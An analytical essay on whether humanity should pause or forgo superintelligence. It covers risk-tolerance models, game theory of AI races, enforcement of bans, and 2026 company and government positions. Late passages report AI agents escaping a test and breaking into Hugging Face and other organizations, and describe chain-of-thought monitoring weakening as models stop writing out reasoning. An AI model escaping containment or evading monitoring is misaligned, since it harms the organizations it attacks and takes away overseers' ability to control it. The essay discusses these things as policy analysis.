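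Bostrom's results favour a pause much more than launching at once or never launching. When safety research can reduce the danger, he usually finds it best to develop AGI quickly and then wait for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Longer waits make sense mainly when the danger starts very high and falls at a moderate pace. Forgoing superintelligence is best only if the danger is extreme and research barely reduces it. One danger of a pause, he notes, is that it could become a permanent ban. Tom Houlden, who extended Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, also found, after correcting an error in his code, that a pause was best in some cases.

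Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence would strengthen the case for waiting. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, he estimates that a 50-year delay would expose them to no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does now. He doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and take time to reach everyone. But superintelligence would face some of the same delays, unless governments let its treatments skip trials, so many of the old and sick people in his argument might not live to benefit.

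### Who would actually take the risk

A company would face a different calculation from a planner who counts everyone. If someone gains G when a launch succeeds and loses L when it ends in extinction, launching pays on average when

p < G / (G + L)

In the earlier example, success would give the world $20 trillion a year, worth $200 trillion today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If we value each of the world's 8 billion lives at $1 million, a tenth of the figure behind Jones's estimate for the United States, together they are worth $8,000 trillion. The world should then accept a risk of catastrophe of at most 200 ÷ 8,200, or about 2.4 per cent. A company already worth $1 trillion that would keep 5 per cent of the gain stands to win $10 trillion and lose $1 trillion. If it counts only its own value, it should accept a risk of up to 10 ÷ 11, or about 91 per cent.

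Ordinary liability law could not close this gap. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and in a lesser catastrophe a company could not pay more in damages than it had. A regulator could make the company take more of the danger into account, but only by acting before the launch.

The people who run the company would die too, and Jones's model suggests that wealth alone should not persuade them to take the risk. With γ at 2, and ignoring ordinary growth, unlimited consumption would justify a 14 per cent chance of death for the average American and 29 per cent for someone consuming half as much. For someone consuming 100 times the average, it would justify only about 0.14 per cent. A rich founder who knowingly takes a large risk must therefore want something other than more consumption, or care unusually little about the danger.

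Growiec and Prettner suspect the latter. They think the public behaviour and careers of some political leaders and heads of AI companies suggest an exceptionally low aversion to extinction risk. If a few such people decide for everyone, humanity could take a gamble that the average person would refuse. Bostrom mentions profit, glory and influence as private reasons for wanting superintelligence sooner. Haggstrom believes that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, and fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage him. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, presented Bostrom's argument in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a heading that ends "so we should go for it".

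The acceptable risk also rises with age. With Bostrom's formulas and a 3 per cent discount rate, a 20-year-old with 60 years left should accept a risk of about 34 per cent in return for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. An 80-year-old leader with ten years left should accept about 76 per cent. Bostrom points out that old people may prefer to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, so a leader's age does not determine what he or she will do.

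An ageing leader also has less reason to wait for better safety research. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research adds more to the chance of surviving the launch than the year's other dangers take away. Suppose a year of research would cut the launch risk from 10 per cent to 9, and humanity's chance of dying out from other causes is 0.1 per cent a year. Humanity as a whole should then wait. But a leader with ten years left to live has roughly a 10 per cent chance of dying during that year, and would launch now if he cared only about his own survival. Binder found that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own lives should accept even larger risks.

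Longtermists, who give people in the distant future nearly as much weight as people alive today, might accept almost no risk or a very high one, depending on what superintelligence brings. In Jones's model, if it brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because the gain is limited but extinction would destroy an endless future. If it also halves mortality, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer. The figure is that high partly because the population keeps growing as fewer people die. In a version of the model where the number of births stays the same every year and doubled lifespans are the only gain, the acceptable risk is 50 per cent.

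Superintelligence might also protect humanity from other causes of extinction. If humanity could otherwise expect to survive for 10,000 years, and a safe superintelligence would extend that to 100,000, launching it would lengthen humanity's expected future at any risk of catastrophe below 90 per cent. This applies Bostrom's surgery argument to the species instead of the patient. The argument is weaker if humanity is in less danger without superintelligence, and Growiec and Prettner estimate that humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely, because a few centuries are a tiny part of humanity's possible future. A longtermist should therefore prefer a long pause to an early gamble, and should forgo superintelligence only if people could never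 make it safe enough.

### Whether a bigger prize justifies a bigger risk

In these models, other things equal, the prospect of greater wealth soon stops raising the acceptable risk when γ is above 1. If γ is 2, someone who would reject a 10 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for 10 per cent growth should also reject it in exchange for unlimited consumption. The prospect of longer lives can justify a much larger risk, provided that narrower AI or ordinary medicine could not deliver them.

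Jones points out that AI is most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances in which it could make people vastly richer. Suppose that a limited system would bring 10 per cent growth with a 4 per cent chance of extinction, while superintelligence would bring unlimited consumption with an 8 per cent chance. On Jones's figures for γ of 2, with no change in mortality, 10 per cent growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9 per cent, and unlimited consumption justifies up to 7.1 per cent. A decision-maker without rivals should therefore build the limited system and forgo superintelligence for as long as its risk stays above 7.1 per cent.

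## When rivals would still race

A government that would forgo superintelligence if it had no rivals might still build it because it expects a rival to. If the rival reasons the same way, both may build something that each considers too dangerous. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when this would happen.

### Two kinds of race

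People who say that no one can safely stop racing usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side prefers restraint if it is confident the other will hold back too. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each would rather share the stag than catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who expects the other to run off after a rabbit should do the same.

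*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a simple model to identify which game rival governments are playing. A government gains W if it wins the race and loses L if its rival wins, and each government loses D in a catastrophe. The chance that the winner loses control of its system and causes the catastrophe is q. If neither government builds superintelligence, nothing changes and both score zero. If both build it, each has an even chance of winning.

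Suppose W and L are both 1 and D is 9. With a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, a government that builds alone scores 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5. Each cell below gives A's score first, then B's.

| Risk of 5% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| A builds | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 0.5 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −0.45 by building and −1.4 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both build and get −0.45, although each would get 0 if both held back.

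| Risk of 20% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1.0 |
| A builds | −1.0, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

With a 20 per cent risk, the same model becomes a stag hunt. A government that builds alone now scores −1.0, so it prefers to hold back if its rival does, but it still prefers to build if its rival builds. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, because neither government can do better by changing course alone.

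### How high the risk has to be

A government whose rival holds back has to choose between zero and (1 − q)W − qD. Restraint is the better choice when

q > W / (W + D)

The threshold is 50 per cent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. This is the earlier rule for a decision-maker without rivals, because a rival that is certain to hold back can be treated as absent, except that W now also includes positional value.

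A larger prize raises the threshold. If D stays at 9 and W rises from 1 to 3, restraint is stable only if the risk is above 25 per cent. So people who say superintelligence is too valuable to give up are right that more value makes restraint harder. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race, because a government cannot lose to a rival that is not building.

A reader of the essay objected that winning might be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, since the winner could shape the whole future. The threshold would then be at least 50 per cent. But if the winner gained only wealth, Jones's estimates imply a much lower threshold. With γ at 2, unlimited consumption justified a risk of about 7 per cent, which means that extinction was about 13 times as bad as the wealth was good. The prize would have to include much longer lives or great power to justify a much higher risk.

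Persuading only one government that the risk is high is not enough to prevent a race, because each government applies the formula to its own estimate of the risk. If A puts it at 20 per cent and B at 5 per cent, B will build regardless of what A does, and A, knowing this, will build too. Carlsmith warns that a government which doesn't believe in the danger may not even want a joint agreement, which makes the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma.

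His own example shows why a race can be a stag hunt even when coming second is worse than coming first. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence alone, 60 per cent if its competitor builds it first, and eventually 10 per cent if neither rushes. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a world led by one's own country is worth 1. Rushing is then worth 0.5, so restraint is better if the more balanced world that follows is worth at least 0.56, since 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.5. But if the competitor rushes, the country should rush too.

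Both examples assume that a second project adds little danger. If the system built by the government that lost the race could also escape and cause a catastrophe, a government might be better off holding back even when its rival was building one. Carlsmith notes that restraint could then be the only rational choice for either side. The case for racing depends partly on the belief that the first superintelligence, if its owner controls it, will stop any dangerous one that comes later.

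### Doubt about the rival

In practice no government can be certain that its rival is holding back. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement whom the essay quotes, considers this decisive. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them and retaliate if someone else does. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents believe, building it amounts to using it. A country that kept its promise not to build it would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a system and controlled it. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

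The essay replies that the threshold can be as low as 10 per cent or even 1 per cent. That is correct if each side trusts the other, but Ash is describing what happens when they don't. Adding doubt to the model requires one more number, r, the chance that the rival is secretly building. A government that holds back when its rival does too saves itself

S = qD − (1 − q)W

compared with building alone. If the rival is in fact building, holding back costs the government

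T = (1 − q)(W + L) / 2

compared with joining the race. Restraint is the better choice as long as r is below S / (S + T). With D at 9, this gives the following limits.

| Value of winning (W) | Cost of losing (L) | Risk of catastrophe | Highest tolerable chance of secret building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 56% |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 19% |
| 1 | 3 | 20% | 38% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 14% |

Modest suspicion is enough to start a race when the risk is only slightly above the threshold, but restraint can survive much more suspicion when the risk is well above it. Doubt also makes it matter how bad losing would be. A larger prize now weakens restraint both by making it more attractive to build alone and by increasing what a trusting government might miss. If W and L are both 1, Ash's figure of more than 50 per cent would be right for a government about 90 per cent sure that its rival was cheating.

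Some American hawks are almost that sure. NIPP, an American think tank, published the claim that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat (NIPP, 2026). On this view, American law would force American companies to comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese ones did not. The precedents offered are German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behaviour during the Cold War. They are a reason to insist on inspections, but weak evidence of what China would do if its leaders thought superintelligence might kill them.

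In a stag hunt, a government can also bring about a race by announcing that its rival will certainly cheat, because the announcement gives the rival a reason to prepare for one. Carlsmith therefore thinks credible signs of willingness to hold back can make mutual restraint more likely. They would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where the rival would prefer to build anyway.

### Slowing down and forgoing

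Most published models describe a milder choice than forgoing superintelligence. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. It receives A, the other receives B, and both bear a cost c if either country accelerated. A country that stays at the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

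(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. If being first is worth 10 more than being second, the extra chance is worth 2, so both countries accelerate unless they expect the added danger to do more harm than that. If they do, they are in a game like the stag hunt.

In this model, a country's temptation to hurry depends on the gap in value between first and second place, not on the total value of AGI. If AGI were worth 100 to the first country and 98 to the second, neither would have much reason to rush. This follows from the assumption that someone will certainly build AGI. If both countries could forgo it, each would have to consider the whole value it was giving up, so a large shared benefit would also tempt them.

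Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose each round whether to accelerate, and earn money from lesser AI until AGI arrives. Each country can threaten to accelerate for good if the other does. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each round, they can expect 19 rounds of these earnings first, so a small advantage per round from going slowly can outweigh a large temptation to accelerate. If the chance is 50 per cent, they can expect only one more round, and the threat is a weak deterrent because nobody can carry it out after AGI arrives. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as companies seem to get closer to AGI.

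*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint co-written by Aguirre, applies a similar analysis to superintelligence. Each of two states can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1. In the harshest version, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C.

Take two equally capable states that are fairly sure that whoever has the greater capability will win (the paper sets its measure of uncertainty at 0.1). If both pause, each still has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to about 82 per cent, so racing is worth

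0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is less than 0.5 when C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, is above about 1.6, so a mutual pause is stable above that level. Pausing while the other state races is worthwhile only when C is above about 8.9. Between the two figures the states are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

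The thresholds fall when there is less to win or when the outcome is less certain. If the loser of the race received 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, the thresholds would be about 0.8 and 5.9. If the measure of uncertainty doubled instead, they would be about 0.8 and 2.2.

Differences in capability also affect whether rivals race. Suppose one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. By the paper's formulas, the leader should pause once C is above about 1.4, even if the follower races. The follower should keep racing against a paused leader until C is above about 3.6, because racing is its only good chance of winning. A leading country may therefore feel safe enough to pause while the country behind it is harder to persuade.

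In both papers, someone still builds the technology after a period of restraint. Roussel and colleagues define a pause as a temporary halt, and a state that accepts one keeps its chance of winning. States that forgo superintelligence give up that chance. To see how much difference this makes, suppose neither state builds and each values the present world at v, on the same scale where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss nothing. If a state that broke the agreement were sure to win, restraint would be stable when

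C > (0.85 − v) / 0.15

C must be above 2.3 if the present world is worth half as much as a win, and above 5 if it is worth a tenth as much. So forgoing can require much more fear of catastrophe than pausing does, especially for a government that thinks the present world is poor compared with what superintelligence could bring.

Repeated dealings do not always help either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as rivals that can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would bring the fastest growth, but in a single round both choose sabotage. Adding repeated rounds, powerful new weapons and the chance to strike first makes the rivalry worse. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes risks, such as misuse and misalignment, that accumulate over time. Here too, cooperation depends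 on a danger that both sides share.

### Whether breakout would destroy an agreement

Aschenbrenner thinks this danger would not be enough to stop rivals from racing. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. He expects any arms control agreement in a close race to be "extremely unstable" because breaking out of it would be too easy. Each side would want to leave first and would fear that the other was about to.

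He prefers that democracies build a healthy lead and then use part of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment. With a lead of only two months, he says, they would have no margin for safety. This plan lets the leader pause briefly but not forgo superintelligence. It also gives everyone else a reason to hurry, since a rival that closes the gap removes the leader's opportunity to pause.

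Katzke and Futerman reply that anyone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive advantage has the strongest reasons not to race for it. A project that threatened to give the United States power over its rivals could provoke them into attacking the project. If they could steal its work, they would have less need to attack, but the project would no longer give the United States much of a lead. A system powerful enough to defeat every army would also be a mortal danger to its own developers if they lost control of it. The few people who controlled it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so an American victory might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

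They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Because a race would be so much worse than mutual restraint, they say, each side would comply even if verification were far from perfect. They also suggest that rational governments might need little enforcement.

That conclusion is too optimistic. How much doubt an agreement can tolerate depends on what a government loses by holding back alone, as well as on how bad a race would be. Katzke and Futerman treat being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case, like extinction. In the earlier model, this raises the loss from holding back alone, L, from 1 to 9. The highest tolerable chance of secret building then falls from 56 to 20 per cent if the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, and from 19 to about 4 per cent if the risk is 12 per cent.

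Their own example shows the same problem. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States regards losing control and Chinese supremacy as equally bad, it will build one. In this example, superintelligence has no positive value to the United States, so fear of Chinese supremacy is enough to start the race.

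Aschenbrenner is therefore right that belief in a decisive advantage makes an agreement fragile, but as Katzke and Futerman argue, an agreement can still be rational. The disagreement depends on how dangerous a state considering breakout thinks its own project would be. A state that hurried to finish before others could respond would have less time for safety, which should make breakout less attractive. But a leader who was confident in his engineers, or desperate for other reasons, might try it anyway.

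### Detection, penalties and sabotage

When the perceived risk of catastrophe is below the threshold, trust is not enough, because each side would cheat even if it were certain that the other was complying. An agreement then needs penalties. Suppose that successful cheating is worth G, others have a chance d of discovering and stopping a secret project in time, and a government caught in this way loses K through sanctions, retaliation and wasted investment. Cheating does not pay if

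d > G / (G + K)

The great value of superintelligence would make a ban harder to enforce. With a 5 per cent risk, the prize W at 1 and D at 9, cheating is worth 0.5. If the penalty K is also 0.5, inspectors and enforcers have to stop more than half of all secret projects. If the prize triples, cheating is worth 2.4, nearly five times as much, because the danger that offsets the prize has not changed. Inspectors and enforcers then have to stop 83 per cent of projects, or governments have to make the penalty almost five times as large.

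Governments may be limited in the penalties they can credibly threaten. A state that built superintelligence might be strong enough to ignore any penalty, so others would have to act before it finished. Suppose a secret project needs six months. If inspectors take three months to notice it and governments take another four to agree on a response, the response will come a month too late.

The time available to respond to cheating depends on what an agreement permits. Access to very capable narrower AI would reduce the added value of superintelligence, and so the temptation to cheat, but it would also give a cheat better tools and leave less to develop. A strict limit would allow more time to respond but give up more of AI's benefits. People who want to forgo superintelligence while keeping most of what AI can do would have to find a limit that left enough time and enough of the benefits.

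Katzke and Futerman are hopeful that a project to build superintelligence could be detected. They cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. Inspections work best when a banned technology looks different from legal ones and is not yet part of ordinary economic and military life. Katzke and Futerman think that AI in general meets neither condition, but that a superintelligence project would meet both. It would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could provide further evidence.

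But companies are already building enormous data centres for AI that is legal, and satellite images can't show what the computers inside are doing. Inspectors would need to learn which models a company was training and how, but companies and armies want to keep that secret. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping military AI out of the data centres that train the largest models, so that inspectors could visit without seeing it. They also concede that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

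Some people would rely on force. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, wants countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a threat of sabotage that they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state could act on this threat without waiting for an international body to agree. The threat could also make a government less afraid to hold back, because it would have a chance of stopping a rival that cheated.

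In the example above, sabotage that stopped four in five secret projects would deter cheating for the smaller prize but not the larger. Carlsmith calls relying on sabotage in this way "dangerously unstable", since it works only while countries cannot defend their projects against it. A state that expected sabotage would put its computers underground or disperse them, which would also hide them from inspectors. A mistaken attack on a legal data centre could also start the war that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent.

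The more a government fears losing, the more force it is willing to use. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, like Fearon, questions whether AI could disarm a nuclear power, and estimates that potentially dozens of warheads would survive an attempt. A government that believed this would have less reason to bomb a suspicious data centre, and could tolerate more uncertainty about its rival. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A country that is harder to defeat has less to fear from losing, so resilience could help an agreement survive even if inspections did not improve.

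### Keeping a ban for good

A pause has to last only until developers can continue safely, but a permanent ban has to hold every year after that too. If the chance of a successful breakout is 1 per cent a year, a ban has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.99 to the power of 100). If it is 0.1 per cent a year, the ban has a 90 per cent chance of lasting one century but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten.

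A state that tries to break out of a ban may fail. If some state tried in 1 per cent of years and the others stopped nine attempts in ten, the chance of a successful breakout would be 0.1 per cent a year. But unlike the treaty on biological weapons, a ban on superintelligence might not survive even one successful breakout.

The yearly chance that the ban fails is also unlikely to stay the same. Suppose it is 0.1 per cent for the first twenty years and then doubles every twenty years as chips and algorithms improve. The ban would then have a 54 per cent chance of surviving the first century and almost no chance of surviving the second. Cheaper technology would also let more states, and eventually companies or criminal groups, attempt a breakout. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be rational in fewer circumstances with more competitors.

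Carlsmith doubts that states could keep up severe restrictions for several decades. Many actors might become able to build dangerous AI, a new government might withdraw from the agreement, and restrictions on research into algorithms are hard to verify. He also worries that when restraint ends, AI might advance faster than people could adapt, because hardware and ideas will have accumulated in the meantime. He therefore prefers standards for each stage of development that let developers continue when they meet them.

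Success in safety research could weaken a permanent ban. In the first model, with D at 9, a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe produced a stag hunt and a 5 per cent risk produced a prisoner's dilemma. If researchers reduced the risk from 20 to 5 per cent, governments that had been content to hold back would each gain by cheating. They would then have to enforce a permanent ban with penalties, because fear would no longer be enough to hold them back. If they had agreed only to a pause, they might resume development at this point, perhaps jointly.

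Roussel and colleagues describe a related problem with a pause. A state will probably wait only until it values getting ahead of its rival more than another month of safety research. It may therefore resume development while the danger is still too high for everyone else, who bear the risk but would not share in the victory. A state that had agreed never to resume would face the same temptation once it thought it could build a reasonably safe system.

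However, the chance of breakout could fall over time. Katzke and Futerman expect trust to grow as each side sees the other complying. Narrower AI might provide more of what people want from superintelligence, and companies and officials might build their businesses and careers around it. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful breakout starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year, to 0.95 per cent in the second year and about 0.6 per cent after ten. The ban then has about an 82 per cent chance of never failing. So a ban could be permanent without perfect enforcement, but only if the chance of breakout falls fast enough.

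A ban would be difficult to sustain if the cost of building superintelligence kept falling. It would have a better chance of lasting if it also slowed research into algorithms and the most advanced chips, rather than prohibiting only superintelligence itself. But slowing that research would also take away some of the narrower AI that made the ban easier to accept.

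## What governments and companies believe about the danger, and what they have done

Fear of catastrophe can restrain a government or company only if its leaders share that fear. Many AI researchers and some company leaders now say publicly that advanced AI could kill everyone, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their work for safety reasons. Those delays have lasted weeks or months, and no leading developer or major power has stopped pursuing superintelligence.

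### What researchers and the public believe

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording the question differently for different respondents. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question was about future AI advances in general, and 10 per cent when it was about people's inability to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second figure should have been no higher than the first. Many respondents evidently had no firm estimate.

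According to Roussel and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent of these researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster. They cite this to support the 15 per cent risk in their model of two states racing to superintelligence, but a typical answer was 10 per cent or less. They also cite an older survey that gave a 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, which could include outcomes far milder than extinction. The 15 per cent represents the danger a state would create by racing, which neither survey covered.

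Polls of the American public show widespread worry but no clear trend. In April 2023 YouGov found that 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. A month later, 61 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that AI threatened humanity. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the institute, say the Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this result, but that poll was more than two years older and asked a different question.

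The institute also published the *Statement on Superintelligence* that month. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Both the statement and the poll question leave room for building superintelligence later, so agreeing with either does not necessarily mean wanting to give it up for good. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

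### What company leaders believe

Some people at the leading companies give higher probabilities than the typical researcher. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees a more than 10 per cent chance that misaligned AI will cause human extinction within the decade, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man* (2026). Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", though he did not say this meant extinction.

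In interviews in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called even a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe unacceptable, according to the Israeli news site Ynet's *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*. If he shared Hubinger's estimate, his own standard would require OpenAI to reduce the danger or stop.

Amodei avoids this conclusion because he thinks the danger depends on how developers behave. A leader who holds that view and trusts his own choices can think that AI in general is very dangerous but that his own project is not. Amodei believes developers can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He wrote of the risks in November 2026 that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". Zvi quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier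 Essay* and complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

OpenAI's leaders have changed their position more. In 2023 Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made a case much like the argument from value. They wrote that the benefits of superintelligence were enormous, that it was getting cheaper to build every year and that the number of people building it was growing quickly. They said stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, reproduces the passage.

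On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They asked other developers to make the same commitment and to accept limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A year earlier OpenAI had said only that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it, as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. The proposed limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something so far beyond their understanding.

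The proposal accepts forgoing superintelligence in principle, but describes a series of pauses. The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and they could raise the limits as safeguards improved and human capabilities grew. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice between eight equally likely words, so a lower number is better.

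That test may become harder to pass. Researchers now monitor models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out, but Brockman expects this to work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. If monitoring never caught up, OpenAI's limits would mean giving up superintelligence. But nobody would be able to enforce them, and the company has not said how far beyond human ability the first limit should be.

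### What Trump and Xi have said

President Trump sees a much smaller danger. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" and said the United States would not let "globalist regulation" control it, according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In September he had dismissed the company leaders' warnings as scenarios that would not happen.

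His praise for "superintelligence" is also weak evidence of what he thinks superintelligence would be worth. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). So when he calls the United States the world leader in superintelligence, he is talking about AI that already exists.

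President Xi Jinping talks more about control. In the summer of 2026 he said AI should be "always under human control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. In Shenzhen he asked Trump to work with him to keep AI under human control. But Global Times, a Chinese newspaper close to the government, described Amodei's September plan for a slowdown as a Cold War tactic for holding China back.

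Neither president has given a probability of catastrophe or suggested that the danger might be a reason not to build superintelligence. Xi can sincerely want AI to stay under human control and also expect Chinese engineers to keep it there. In the game theory models, a leader who believes his engineers will keep control wants to build superintelligence whatever his rival does, unless he expects a penalty for building it.

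### What companies have done

Semafor and Transformer reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and adopted a policy under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is what the argument from value predicts, since keeping a promise to stop means giving up more as rivals get closer.

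By late July, 1,178 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Inc. Russia. The letter asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if that became necessary, which is a smaller request than an immediate pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused the training of one of the models involved, and in August it stopped much of its development work for two weeks. Brockman said the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations.

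On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down whenever safeguards could not keep pace with capabilities. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak for serious deception or cyberattacks. He now thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

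OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models. On 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than eight weeks later, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects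 continued.

Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of foresight than OpenAI's pauses, most of which came soon after something went wrong. Anthropic also did more than its February policy required, since, according to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### What the delays cost

A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American competitor. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size. Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote that it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the blog Tech Trenches.

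A six-week delay costs a company very little compared with forgoing superintelligence. At an annual discount rate of 10 per cent, receiving an endless stream of income six weeks late reduces its value today by about 1 per cent. Losing ground to rivals could make the cost several times higher, but a company that gave up superintelligence would lose the whole stream. A company's willingness to accept a short delay is therefore little evidence that it would give up superintelligence.

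Anthropic is also progressing fast enough to make up for the delay. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the company's internal data and estimated that it was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all of this progress stopped for six weeks, the company would advance about as far in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to in 92.

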